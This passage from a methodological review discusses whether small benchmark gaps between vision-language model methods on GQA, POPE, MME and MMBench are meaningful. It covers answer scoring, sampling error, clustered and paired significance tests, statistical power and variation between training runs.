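In this graph the steps lead to "red", which becomes the reference answer. Because no person has to write or answer the questions, Hudson and Manning could generate 22 million of them for 113,000 images. But mistakes in the graph carry over into the reference answers.

The number of steps can overstate how much reasoning a question requires. *Calibrating Concepts and Operations* (Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2021) found that many GQA questions contain more detail than necessary. One example is "What does the little boy in front of the table hold?" If there is only one boy in the picture, a model can ignore "little" and "in front of the table".

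### Balancing and the 2019 baselines

The answers to many questions about everyday scenes are easy to guess, because most tomatoes are red and most tables are wooden. Hudson and Manning reduced this problem by removing questions with common answers. They grouped the questions first by type of answer, such as color, and then by type and object, such as the color of apples. Within each group, they discarded questions at random until the answers were more evenly spread, but kept the answers in the same order of frequency, so the most common color of apples stayed the most common. They also removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix of question types. These steps cut the 22 million questions to 1.7 million.

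Guessing still worked fairly well on GQA. Hudson and Manning report that a model that never saw the image answered 42.1% of the questions correctly, though their results table gives 41.1%. It got 61.9% on questions with two possible answers and 22.7% on open ones. Strong models of the time reached 54.1% overall, and people reached 89.3%.

Hudson and Manning calculated the human score on GQA from the majority answer of five online workers on each of 4,000 questions. The workers could see suggestions from GQA's vocabulary. One person answering without suggestions would probably score lower.

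Li, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that GQA's balanced splits contain about 13,000 questions for test-dev and 95,000 for test. Method B's 0.4-point lead on test-dev amounts to about 50 questions, and many of GQA's questions share an image.

### Exact match and synonyms

GQA's standard accuracy counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer exactly. If the reference is "bike", "bicycle" is marked wrong. Luo, Sampat and colleagues (2021), in *'Just because you are right, doesn't mean I am wrong'*, reviewed 600 test-dev questions. For 9.1% of them, a synonym or a more general word would also have been right, and for another 1.0% the singular or plural would have been. A further 7.0% had several correct answers for other reasons, such as a place that one person might call a road and another a street.

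They then used dictionaries and language models to list alternative answers, and rescored two leading models of the time, giving each alternative partial credit based on how well it could replace the reference answer.

| Model | Exact match | With alternative answers |
|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 60.13 | 64.39 |
| LXMERT | 60.06 | 64.55 |
| LXMERT, trained with alternative answers | 59.02 | 65.22 |

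Both original models scored more than four points higher under the lenient rule, and their order reversed, though the gap between them was tiny under either rule. The last row matters more for comparing methods. Luo, Sampat and colleagues trained LXMERT to accept several answers as correct, and its score rose 0.7 points under the lenient rule but fell one point under exact match. Judged only by the standard score, the new training would have looked like a failure. The lenient score is imperfect too, because it accepts some loose alternatives, such as "player" for "batter", and the new training rewarded those same alternatives.

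Exact match lowers some models' scores more than others, which affects comparisons between them. *Improving the Cross-Lingual Generalisation in Visual Question Answering* (2022) tested two models on xGQA, a version of GQA in several languages. When it also accepted synonyms from a dictionary, one model gained between 0.9 and 1.85 points, depending on the setting, and the other between 3.42 and 4.56.

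An answer's format can affect its score even more than its vocabulary. Liu and colleagues scored Flamingo and MiniGPT-4 on 1,000 GQA questions. Under exact match, Flamingo scored 33.6% and MiniGPT-4 scored 22.4%. When GPT-3.5 instead rated each answer's closeness to the reference from 1 to 5, the averages were 2.75 and 2.74. Exact match had given MiniGPT-4 no credit for replies such as "leather bag is on right side" where the reference was "right". Differences this large are less likely between two versions of one model, especially if its training included GQA questions, which would have taught it the expected words. But a method that slightly changes which synonym a model prefers could produce a gap of 0.4 points.

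*From Training-Free to Adaptive* (2024) removes most of the ambiguity in wording by keeping only the 5,677 questions, about half of the evaluation set, that ask for yes or no or offer a choice between alternatives. But these are also the kinds of question on which the 2019 model without images did best.

### GQA's other scores

Hudson and Manning did not intend accuracy to stand alone. They defined several further scores, including these four:

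- **Consistency:** how often a model is right on questions whose answers follow from one it has already answered correctly. A model that calls an apple red should not then say that it is green.
- **Validity:** how often the answer is of the right type, such as a color for a question about color.
- **Plausibility:** how often the answer makes sense for the object. Red is a plausible color for an apple and purple is not.
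- **Grounding:** how much of a model's attention, meaning the weight it gives to each part of the image, falls on the region that the question is about.

A model can score well on validity and plausibility without seeing the images. The 2019 model without images scored 87.3% on plausibility, higher than the 84.5% of the best model that used them. Measuring grounding requires access to a model's attention weights, which companies that offer models only through an online service usually do not provide.

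Consistency is the most useful of the four for judging a small gap. People scored 98.4% on it, the best model 81.6% and the model without images 68.7%. If method B's 50 extra correct answers on GQA came from better vision, we would expect method B to do better on the related questions too. Most current papers report only accuracy, so readers cannot check whether it does.

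## Three views of what a small gap shows

Researchers take roughly three positions on what a lead like method B's shows. The controlled-comparison view is that a small gap is informative if both methods were tested under the same conditions. The noise view is that many small gaps could be due to chance, and a single pair of scores cannot rule that out. The validity view is that even a gap that is certainly not due to chance may have little to do with visual ability. These views overlap, since many people who worry about noise also worry about validity.

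### The controlled-comparison view

Few researchers argue for this view at length. It shows mainly in how they design tests and lay out results tables.

MME, MMBench and POPE, the three tests from 2023, were all designed to compare models fairly. Fu and colleagues accept that the wording of an instruction can change a model's output considerably, so in MME they give every model the same short one. They argue that a good model should cope with a simple instruction that nobody has tuned for it. In MMBench, Liu and colleagues also use one prompt for all models, and they designed CircularEval to reduce the reward for guessing.

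Li and colleagues measured how much wording matters on POPE. Across four wordings of the question, LLaVA's F1 had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for its scores on CHAIR. (LLaVA answered yes to nearly everything, however, which left its F1 little room to move.)

Papers on methods control for more, because they compare variants of a single model. *Capturing Token Tendencies for Training-Free Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports results on all four tests and describes running every method with an identical setup and computing environment. In such a comparison, the gap cannot come from a better language model or more training data, since the methods share both. They are also tested on the same questions, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores.

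Holders of this view also cite gains that recur across tests. *Layer-Aware Position Embeddings for Visual Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) changes how a model records the positions of the visual tokens it keeps. With LLaVA-1.5-13B, this gave higher average accuracy than the better of two alternatives, by 0.8 points when added to one compression method and 1.9 when added to another. The paper stresses that the gains appear on individual tests as well as in the average, although its results include a few small exceptions. The method in *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning* (2026) beat an older one, DivPrune, by at least 0.4 points on all ten tests when both kept 32 of 576 visual tokens.

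Someone who holds this view would point out that method B led on all four tests in the invented example. If the methods were equally good and the tests were independent, that would happen only one time in sixteen. They could add that progress often comes in small steps, so a field that ignored every gain below two points would discard many real improvements.

The argument covers only comparisons within one paper, since different papers can report different scores even for the same unaltered model.

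### The noise view

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, objects to what he calls a "highest number is best" mentality, in which researchers print the top score in bold without checking whether chance could explain the lead. He treats an evaluation as an experiment in which the test questions are a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, and the aim is to learn how a model would do on that larger set. In one of his invented examples, a model loses on two tests out of three, but its single win is the only difference too large to attribute to chance, so counting wins would favor the wrong model.

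*Evaluating Variance in Visual Question Answering Benchmarks* (SR, 2025) makes a similar argument about training. It notes that papers often attribute gains of 0.5 to 1% to a change in a model's design. But on some tests, training the same model again changed the score enough to make that attribution doubtful.

Neither paper establishes the stronger claim, sometimes made, that most reported gains are within the noise. Miller does not estimate how many published gains are due to chance, and SR found that some tests were much steadier than others.

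People who hold this view accept the tests but want researchers to get more out of the same answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the error due to the choice of questions from the error due to a model answering the same question differently each time. It argues that a paired comparison, which compares two models question by question, can detect differences several times smaller. Someone who holds the noise view may therefore trust a half-point gap if the paired results support it.

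Several papers from 2026 already work this way:

- *Wait, Which Look Should Multimodal Reasoning Models Believe?* (2026) reports averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.1 and 1.2 points. It gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.9 to 4.4 points for its overall gain.
- *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks* (2026) compares every pair of models question by question and corrects for the large number of comparisons. On one task, scores ran from 46.6% to 55.3%, yet most of the differences between models could have been chance.
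- *The Cost of Language* (2026) gives an interval for each score and explains what it covers. The model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so the intervals reflect only the limited number of questions. With 132 questions, the interval around a score of 47.7% runs from 39.4% to 56.2%.

Other papers still omit error bars and significance tests. *When Depth Lies* (2026), which introduces a test about mirrors, states that it reports accuracies without them.

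The noise view has a lot in common with the controlled-comparison view, since a paired comparison is a controlled one, but they differ on whether control is enough. In Miller's view, using the same questions reduces the error, but researchers still have to calculate how much is left.

### The validity view

If researchers retrained both methods twenty times, tested them on thousands of new MMBench-style questions, and found that method B always kept its lead, noise would no longer be a plausible explanation. But method B might be winning because it guesses better from the wording of the questions. Its lead would then be repeatable without being an improvement in vision.

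DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, takes this position furthest in *DatBench*. It argues that gains of a few percent more plausibly come from overfitting to a test's quirks than from greater ability. Its main reason is that many test items are flawed. In some tests, models can answer up to 70% of the questions without the image, and in others up to 42% of the items are ambiguous or have wrong answers. Both figures are worst cases, and the 70% comes from VQA-v2, which is not one of the four tests here.

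Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark* that the tests are unsuited to comparing compression methods. These methods try to preserve the important details of an image, but simply shrinking the image often gave better scores. Liao and colleagues conclude that many questions do not need those details and so are irrelevant to the comparison. They call these questions noise, whereas Miller uses the word for chance error, which more questions would reduce.

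In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) randomly removed three quarters of the visual tokens from two models, which lost only about three points of accuracy on POPE. Without any image, accuracy was close to chance. The researchers therefore claim that a rough impression of the image is often enough for the right answer, not that models ignore images.

If most questions are easy in this way, they can also hide differences between methods. Li and colleagues, who deleted visual tokens at random, rescored several compression methods on nine tests. They divided each test's questions into three groups and gave the groups equal weight, so that the largest group no longer dominated. With 128 tokens kept and the groups weighted by size, FastV trailed DivPrune by 0.3 points (90.9 against 91.2). With equal weights, FastV led by 7.7 points (78.9 against 71.2), a reversal that an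 error bar on the original gap would not have revealed.

These researchers also want to keep the tests. DatologyAI filters and rewrites existing questions, and Liao and colleagues select the harder ones as an additional test for compression methods.

### How large is each source of error?

People who trust controlled comparisons expect chance, prompts, software and wrong reference answers together to change a gap by well under a point, while people who hold the noise view expect them to change it by about as much as the gap itself.

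What a small gap shows depends on the kind of study. Many compression methods involve no training, so variation between training runs does not affect them. If the model also always picks its most likely next word, the main remaining source of chance error is the choice of questions. When a paper proposes a new way to train a model, both the training run and the choice of questions add chance error. Even for one model, the standard deviation between SR's training runs was 0.04 points on one test and 4.2 points on another, which had only 76 questions.

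Suppose someone measured the standard error of method B's 0.8-point lead on MMBench, including every relevant source of chance error. If it were 0.2 points, people who hold the noise view should accept the lead. If it were 0.8 points, people who trust controlled comparisons should stop citing the lead as evidence. Neither result would change the minds of people who hold the validity view.

### Does the error cancel in a controlled comparison?

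Even a large error does not change the gap between two methods if it affects both equally. A wrong reference answer, for example, leaves the gap unchanged when both methods gave the same reply, but can change it when their replies differed.

Suppose method B's ten-question lead comes from 35 questions that only B got right and 25 that only A got right. If the reference answers to six of B's 35 were wrong and A's answers were correct, fixing the references would put A ahead, 31 to 29.

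A comparison can also be less controlled than it looks. In *An AI4AI Framework for Visual Token Pruning*, the scores of the uncompressed LLaVA-1.5-7B on all four tests are identical to those in *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability*. This suggests that researchers copied them from an earlier paper instead of running the model again. The new method's compressed model scores 70.6 on MMBench, almost six points above the uncompressed model. The two scores may come from different software or different versions of the test, in which case the method did not cause part of the gap.

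Researchers could settle this by rescoring many pairs of similar methods with corrected answers, other prompts and other harnesses. If the gaps kept their direction and most of their size, critics should accept that these errors mostly cancel. If small gaps often reversed, a paper would need to do more than say that it used the same setup for every method.

### Do several tests count as separate evidence?

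*Replay Before You Reply* (2026) computes a confidence interval for a method's average gain on 12 tests by repeatedly drawing 12 tests from that set, with replacement, and measuring the spread of the averages. The interval shows how consistent the gain is from test to test, but it treats each test as a separate observation.

That assumption can fail in two ways. First, a method could raise scores on all four tests by making a model more likely to answer in the expected format, without improving its perception of images. Second, tests can share a weakness. If ten tests all reward a rough impression of the image, their results will probably agree, but that agreement is little evidence of how well a model perceives fine detail.

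Researchers could train the same model many times and check whether its scores on different tests rise and fall together. If the scores did, someone who relies on a model's lead on all four benchmarks should count it as fewer than four pieces of evidence. If small, consistent gains on these benchmarks usually predicted gains on a new and quite different test, holders of the other two views should give such gains more weight.

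### Is the difference one of vision?

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as seeing. A rough impression of a photograph is also vision, and it may be enough for an app that sorts holiday pictures, but it would not be enough for one that reads medicine labels. A claim that a method preserves fine detail therefore needs more support than a claim that it preserves general performance.

The most direct check on method B is to take the questions it answered correctly and A did not, and ask them again without the image or with a much smaller one. If B still tends to answer them correctly when A does not, someone who trusts controlled comparisons can still believe that B scores higher, but should give up the claim that it sees better. If B's lead holds up on questions that nobody can answer without the fine details, and the answers to those questions are correct, someone who holds the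 validity view should accept it as a difference in vision, even if it is small.

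## Sampling error on a finite set of questions

Method B leads by about ten questions on MMBench dev. How much this lead matters depends partly on how much it would have changed if Liu and colleagues had collected different questions of the same kind. Researchers can estimate that change from the two models' existing answers.

### Why a score on a fixed set is an estimate

Every paper that uses POPE's adversarial split tests models on the same 3,000 questions, and a model that always picks its most likely next word should give the same replies each time. If model B answers 18 more of these questions correctly than model A, that difference has no sampling error as long as it describes only these questions.

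The objection is correct for claims about those exact 3,000 questions. Sida Wang's *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives examples where people care only about the exact questions asked, such as a driving theory test whose questions are public, or a famous open problem. But human annotators have already marked the cars in POPE's 500 photographs, so nobody needs a model to find them. The score is of interest because it suggests how the model would do on other photographs.

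Wang illustrates the difference with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A answers 50 correctly and model B answers 52. Each model always gives the same answer to the same question, so running the test again would not change the scores. But if each new question has an even chance of being one that A gets right, A's score has a standard deviation of five questions from one set of 100 to the next, so B's lead of two could easily disappear on another set.

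Miller assumes that the questions are a random sample from a much larger set, which is an idealization. One could build a second POPE from 500 other COCO photographs, but Fu and colleagues wrote MME's questions by hand and did not draw them from a larger set. The standard error probably understates how much a score would change on a test built by other people, who would choose other kinds of images and ask about them differently. It also can't reveal gaps in what a test covers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech. The test's results could be very precise and still miss part of the problem.

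Some leaderboards treat their questions as fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of 89 command-line tasks, publishes intervals that reflect only repeated runs of the same tasks. In Messing's reanalysis, these intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighboring pairs of models. When Messing also counted the error from the choice of tasks and from the software that ran the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

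### The standard error of one score

Suppose that a model would answer a share *p* of all possible questions correctly. Its result on one random question is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, which has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent questions divides the variance by *n*, so

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

About 95% of the time, the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of the model's true average. In practice, researchers put the observed score in place of *p*. *Curriculum Learning for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2023) gives the number of questions in GQA's test-dev split used below, and the scores are typical round figures.

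| Split | Questions | Accuracy | Standard error | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, one split | 3,000 | 88% | 0.59 | ±1.2 |
| MMBench dev | about 1,290 | 63% | 1.34 | ±2.6 |
| MMBench test | about 1,930 | 75% | 0.99 | ±1.9 |
| GQA test-dev | 12,578 | 62% | 0.43 | ±0.85 |

Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

On MMBench, *n* is the number of questions, not the number of CircularEval passes. A model may give about 5,000 answers on the dev split, but these are not independent, because the rotations of a question share the same image and wording.

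On POPE, F1 has a slightly larger standard error than accuracy. The counts that Jayakumar and Thilak report for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the adversarial split give a standard error of about 0.75 points for F1 and 0.68 for accuracy.

Averaging POPE's three splits reduces sampling error less than the total of 9,000 questions suggests, because the splits share the same 1,500 yes-questions. For a model with 88% accuracy on both yes- and no-questions, the standard error formula with *n* = 9,000 gives 0.34 points. Accounting for the shared questions raises this to 0.48 points, the same as for a test with 4,500 questions.

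### Questions that share an image

The formula assumes questions are independent, but GQA has many questions about each image. The Hugging Face copy of Hudson and Manning's data lists 398 images for the balanced test-dev split, with an average of 31.6 questions per image.

Mistakes on these questions tend to occur together. One example image in Hudson and Manning's paper shows a tray on a table, and three of its five questions ask what color the tray is, whether there is fruit to its left and whether there are cups to its left. A model that overlooks the tray could get all three wrong. The questions used for GQA's consistency score are linked even more closely.

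Miller adjusts for this with a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related questions, such as those about one image. If *s* is the result on a question and *s̄* the average over all questions, then

clustered variance = ordinary variance + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)

where "ordinary variance" is the square of the usual standard error, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions *i* and *j* in the same cluster. If a model tends to get an image's questions right or wrong together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. If results within an image are unrelated, the sum is close to zero.

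A rule of thumb follows when every image has the same number of questions, *m*, and the results on any two of them have an average correlation of *r*. There are then *n*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs, and each adds *r* times the variance of a single result. The ordinary variance is therefore multiplied by

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

and the standard error by the square root of that. Dividing *n* by the same factor gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

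| Correlation *r* | POPE split (*m* = 6): equivalent questions | POPE split: 95% limits | GQA test-dev (*m* = 31.6): equivalent questions | GQA test-dev: 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | ±1.2 | 12,578 | ±0.85 |
| 0.05 | 2,400 | ±1.3 | about 5,000 | ±1.35 |
| 0.1 | 2,000 | ±1.4 | about 3,100 | ±1.7 |
| 0.2 | 1,500 | ±1.6 | about 1,800 | ±2.3 |

With a correlation of only 0.1, GQA test-dev is about as informative as 3,100 independent questions, roughly the size of one POPE split. The number of questions per GQA image also varies, which usually increases the error somewhat.

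The correlation has to come from a model's actual results, and it can differ a lot between tests. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on three text tests. Using the rule of thumb in reverse gives a rough value of *r* for each:

- **DROP**, with 588 passages and about 16 questions on each: the clustered error was 3.05 times as large, so *r* is about 0.54.
- **MGSM**, with 250 math problems in ten languages each: 1.88 times as large, so *r* is about 0.28.
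- **RACE-H**, with 1,045 passages and three or four questions on each: 1.10 times as large, so *r* is about 0.09.

On POPE, the correlation between answers about the same image could be small or even negative, because a cluttered photograph that makes a model more likely to say yes will help it on the yes-questions and hurt it on the no-questions. The same can happen on MME, where XComposer-VL's OCR answers have a correlation of −0.33. That figure comes from only one model and 20 images, but it suggests that clustering is a much smaller concern for POPE than for GQA.

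### MME's chance error

The natural unit for calculating sampling error on MME is the image, because accuracy+ depends on both questions about an image. An image scores 0 if the model gets both questions wrong, 50 if it gets one right, and 200 if it gets both right (100 for accuracy and 100 for accuracy+). The subtask score is the average of these image scores, so its standard error is the standard deviation of the image scores divided by the square root of the number of images.

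Take a model that gets both questions right for 50% of the images, one right for 45% and neither right for 5%:

- average = 0.50 × 200 + 0.45 × 50 = 122.5
- variance = 0.50 × 200² + 0.45 × 50² − 122.5² = 6,119
- standard deviation = 78.2

The standard error on a subtask with 20 images is 78.2/√20, or about 17.5 points. If subtasks are independent, their variances add, so the summed score on MME's four 20-image subtasks has a standard error of about 35 points (17.5 × √4).

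A stronger model has a similar sampling error. If it gets both questions right for 70% of the images and one right for 20% in each of the ten perception subtasks, it averages 150 points per subtask, or 1,500 in total, close to LLaVA-1.5-7B's score. The standard error of that total is about 36 points, which gives 95% limits of about 70 points either way. The five smallest subtasks account for 87% of the variance. If every image counted equally, the standard error would be about 24 points.

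### Comparing two models on the same questions

A paired comparison removes the part of the error that comes from a set being easy or hard for both models. Give each question +1 if only B answers it correctly, −1 if only A does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. B's lead is the average of these numbers. If B alone is right on *W* questions and A alone on *L*, then

lead = (*W* − *L*)/*n*

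standard error = √(*W* + *L* − (*W* − *L*)²/*n*)/*n*, or nearly √(*W* + *L*)/*n* when the lead is small

*z* = lead/standard error ≈ (*W* − *L*)/√(*W* + *L*)

Here *z* is the lead measured in standard errors. By convention, researchers call a lead statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96. The scores of two equally good models would differ by more than this, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

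The size of the test has dropped out of the last formula. Questions on which the models agree reveal nothing about which is better, so only the disagreements count. A one-point lead on 3,000 questions can therefore be strong or weak evidence:

| Analysis | Only B right | Only A right | Lead | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired, few disagreements | 120 | 90 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Paired, many disagreements | 250 | 220 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
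| Unpaired, both models near 88% | Not used | Not used | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The unpaired analysis adds the two models' variances as if each had answered a different set of questions, which gives a standard error of 0.59 × √2, or 0.84 points. The test is valid, but it discards information when the models tend to miss the same questions.

If method B's ten-question lead on MMBench dev came from 35 wins and 25 losses, *z* would be 1.3. Readers usually cannot calculate *z* because papers print only the two scores. With scores of 62.9 and 63.7, there could be anywhere from about 10 to about 950 disagreements, so *z* could be anywhere from 3.2 down to 0.3. Readers could calculate *z* if papers also printed *W* and *L*.

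Without those counts, a rule of thumb from Wang can help. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of the difference on most tests was about as large as the standard error of one model's score, which means the share of questions on which two models disagreed was close to *p*(1 − *p*). Under this rule, a lead is significant if it is at least as large as the 95% margin of error of a single score, so two models near 88% on a POPE split would have to be 1.2 points apart.

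Wang's data come from text tests, and two versions of one model might disagree less often than two separate models. Heavy compression can still change many answers. In Li, Chen and colleagues' test of Qwen3-VL-8B, 16.6% of answers switched between right and wrong, the rate Wang's rule would give for two models at 79% accuracy. If methods A and B disagreed that often on MMBench dev, they would disagree on about 214 questions, and the ten-question lead would have a *z* of 0.7.

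The calculations no longer require much work. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free software library that takes a table of each model's result on each question and returns the lead, a 95% interval and a significance test. One of its tests randomly flips the sign of each question's difference many times to see how often chance alone produces a lead as large as the real one. Another, McNemar's test, uses only *W* and *L*. With a small correction, it gives a *z* of 2.0 for 120 wins and 90 losses. For clustered questions, the library can repeatedly draw whole clusters (images, on GQA) instead of single questions and measure how much the result varies.

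Chandrahas reanalyzed a published table of nine language models on MMLU, a text test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighboring models, measuring 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, were not significant. The analysis was unpaired because question-level answers were not public, and a paired one could have found more of the gaps significant. Chandrahas also adjusted for all 36 possible comparisons among the nine models. The 0.8-point gap, between models at 89.1% and 89.9%, has an unpaired *z* of about 2.2 and would have been significant if it were the only comparison. The same gap on MMBench's 1,930 test questions would have a *z* of about 0.8.

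Paired comparisons still need to be adjusted for clusters. In a paired comparison, *r* is the correlation between the differences on two questions about the same image. It should usually be lower than for single scores, because an image that is hard for both models no longer contributes to it. It will not be zero if, for example, a compression method discards the tokens that contained a tray and both questions ask about the tray.

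### Question noise and answer noise

The two kinds of chance error that Wang separates, question noise and answer noise, add up as variances:

total variance = variance from the choice of questions + variance from the model's varying answers

Researchers can reduce the answer noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. They can reduce the question noise only by adding questions or by comparing models in pairs. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, and by 8 points in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Pairing removes much of the question noise, and averaging removes much of the answer noise, which is most of what remains.

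Averaging does not help when a model always picks its most likely next word, as models often do on the four tests here. This setting also does not necessarily make the comparison more precise, as an example from Miller shows. Suppose that a model answering partly at random has some chance of being right on each question, and that these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance from the choice of questions is 1/12, and the variance from varying answers is 1/6. If the model instead always gives its most likely answer, it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance from varying answers disappears, but the variance from the choice of questions triples to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Wang found something similar on CRUXEval, another coding test, where a less random setting changed the shares of the two kinds of variance but left their total about the same.

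For short answers, Miller recommends scoring the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer instead of whether its answer is correct. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.7 on a POPE question would score 0.7 if the object is present and 0.3 if it is not. In the example above, this cuts the variance from 1/4 to 1/12. However, the score is no longer the share of correct answers, so researchers cannot compare it with earlier results.

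Neither part of Wang's split, as researchers usually measure it, includes the effect of training a model again, which can be larger than both.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

Messing extends the calculation to choices such as the wording of the prompt and, when an AI model grades the answers, which model grades them. Each choice has its own variance, which can be reduced by averaging over several prompts or graders but not by adding questions. A conventional confidence interval on a large test can therefore be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

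Messing shows this with 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. AI graders scored the same pairs using several prompts, and Messing treated the average over all graders and prompts as the correct value. With a single grader and prompt, conventional 95% intervals contained that value about 95% of the time when they used 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time when they used 2,000.

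An early version of the paper reports that conventional standard errors are 40 to 60% smaller than they should be, so the real error is 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The current version gives a figure of 53 to 70%, and only for two applications scored by AI models, one about safety and one about political ideology. In the safety application, the choice of graders accounted for 44% of the variance, the largest share, while the prompt's wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%.

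These figures do not transfer directly to the four image tests, which all have answer keys. The closest case in Messing's study is MMLU, which also has one. Conventional 95% intervals on MMLU contained the right value 91 to 93% of the time at worst, so they were somewhat too narrow but still useful.

### The smallest gap a test can detect

A significance test can miss a real difference. If B's true lead is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured lead will fall short of the threshold about half the time. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. To reach it, the true lead must be larger by another 0.84 standard errors:

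smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

With 210 disagreements on a POPE split, the standard error is 0.48 points, so a measured lead of about 0.95 points is significant. A true lead must be 1.35 points to reach significance in 80% of draws. Detecting a true lead of half a point with the same reliability would take about 22,000 questions, more than seven times as many as the split has.

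Low power also exaggerates the leads that reach significance. If B is truly half a point better on that split, its measured lead will be significant less than a fifth of the time. When it is, the measured lead will be at least 0.95 points, nearly double the real one. If researchers mainly publish significant results, the literature will therefore overstate small improvements.

Miller recommends at least 1,000 questions for a new test, after calculating in one example that 969 are enough to detect a three-point difference. However, the variances and correlation assumed in the example give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, not the stated 1/9, so about 730 questions would be enough. Either way, a test of this size is designed to detect gaps of about three points, but papers often use MMBench dev to compare methods less than one point apart.

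For each test, the cells of the final table show the smallest measured gap that is significant, followed by the true gap that researchers would detect 80% of the time. The accuracies are those used earlier in this section. The paired figures assume that on 10% of the questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. They grow with the square root of that share, so halving it lowers them by about 30%.

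For MME, the table assumes that models get both questions right for 70% of the images and one right for 20%. In the paired columns, the 10% of questions on which the two models' results differ all belong to separate images, and in three quarters of these cases one model gets both questions right and the other gets only one. The POPE figures are for accuracy, and the gaps required for F1 are slightly larger. Except in the second GQA row, the table assumes that results on questions about the same image are uncorrelated. All figures are for one comparison chosen in advance and don't account for the effects of retraining, prompts or wrong labels.

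All four of method B's leads, in the last column, are below the paired thresholds. Its GQA lead comes closest, and would be significant if the two methods disagreed on fewer than about 5% of the questions and the differences were uncorrelated within images.

| Test | Paired: significant / 80% power | Unpaired: significant / 80% power | Method B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE, one split | 1.1 / 1.6 | 1.6 / 2.4 | 0.6 |
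| MMBench dev | 1.7 / 2.5 | 3.7 / 5.3 | 0.8 |
| MMBench test | 1.4 / 2.0 | 2.7 / 3.9 | – |
| GQA test-dev, *r* = 0 | 0.6 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 1.7 | 0.4 |
| GQA test-dev, *r* = 0.05 | 0.9 / 1.3 | 1.9 / 2.7 | 0.4 |
| MME perception (of 2,000) | 53 / 76 | 99 / 141 | 15 |
| MME total (of 2,800) | 71 / 102 | 132 / 188 | – |

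## Variation between training runs and repeated answers

Training the same model twice with the same data and settings usually produces slightly different scores. When methods A and B both involve training, method B's lead could therefore come from one lucky run. Some models also answer the same question differently when asked again. Both kinds of variation are in addition to sampling error.

### Training the same model ten times

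A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of new weights and the order of the examples. SR trained LLaVA-1.5-7B five times with different seeds and five times with the same seed, with all other settings fixed. For four sizes of InternVL2.5, SR repeated only the last training stage, because the data for the first stage are not public. The 14 tests included GQA and POPE but not MME or MMBench. The table gives standard deviations in points for some of these 14 tests, with a range where there are several splits or model sizes.

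| Test | Questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B, different seeds | LLaVA-1.5-7B, same seed | InternVL2.5, different seeds | InternVL2.5, same seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 12,578 | 0.20 | 0.07 | – | – |
| POPE, three splits | about 3,000 each | 0.20–0.37 | 0.29–0.34 | 0.15–0.47 | 0.16–0.62 |
| SEED-Bench (general multiple choice) | 14,233 | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.24–0.33 | 0.18–0.26 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.51–1.44 | 0.64–1.88 |
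| MM-Vet (open answers, graded by GPT) | 217 | 1.08 | 0.58 | 0.63–3.09 | 1.06–1.65 |
| V* (positions of objects) | 76 | 4.22 | 0.75 | – | – |

On GQA and POPE, retraining typically moved a score by a few tenths of a point. The largest deviations were on the smallest tests, where a few answers change the score a lot; on V*, for example, 4.22 points is about three questions.

Using the same seed did not reliably make the scores steadier. However, the two LLaVA columns are hard to compare because their average scores also differ, by 1.4 points on GQA (62.6 and 61.3) and 2.6 on POPE random (87.1 and 84.6). Seed variation is far too small to explain these differences, so some other setting probably changed between the two sets of runs.

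Two papers from 2026 report figures for the missing tests. Liu and Wu (2026) trained two variants of LLaVA-1.5-7B three times each in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*. The standard deviations were 0.1 to 0.2 points on MMBench and POPE, 6 to 8 points on MME perception and 1 to 11 points on MME cognition. Scores may vary more in full training, because Liu and Wu trained only 3% of the weights and a configuration error kept the order of the examples the same in every run. Even with these figures, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 8 to 11 points on MME perception, so method B's 15-point lead is less than two standard deviations.

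*Perturb, Repair, Verify* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B three times with a method for checking captions against images, and found deviations of 0.31 points on MMBench and 0.09 on POPE. In a single run, the MMBench score went from 72.2 to 71.7 and then to 72.3 as training continued, so when training stops can change a score about as much as the seed does.

### How one seed can produce different models

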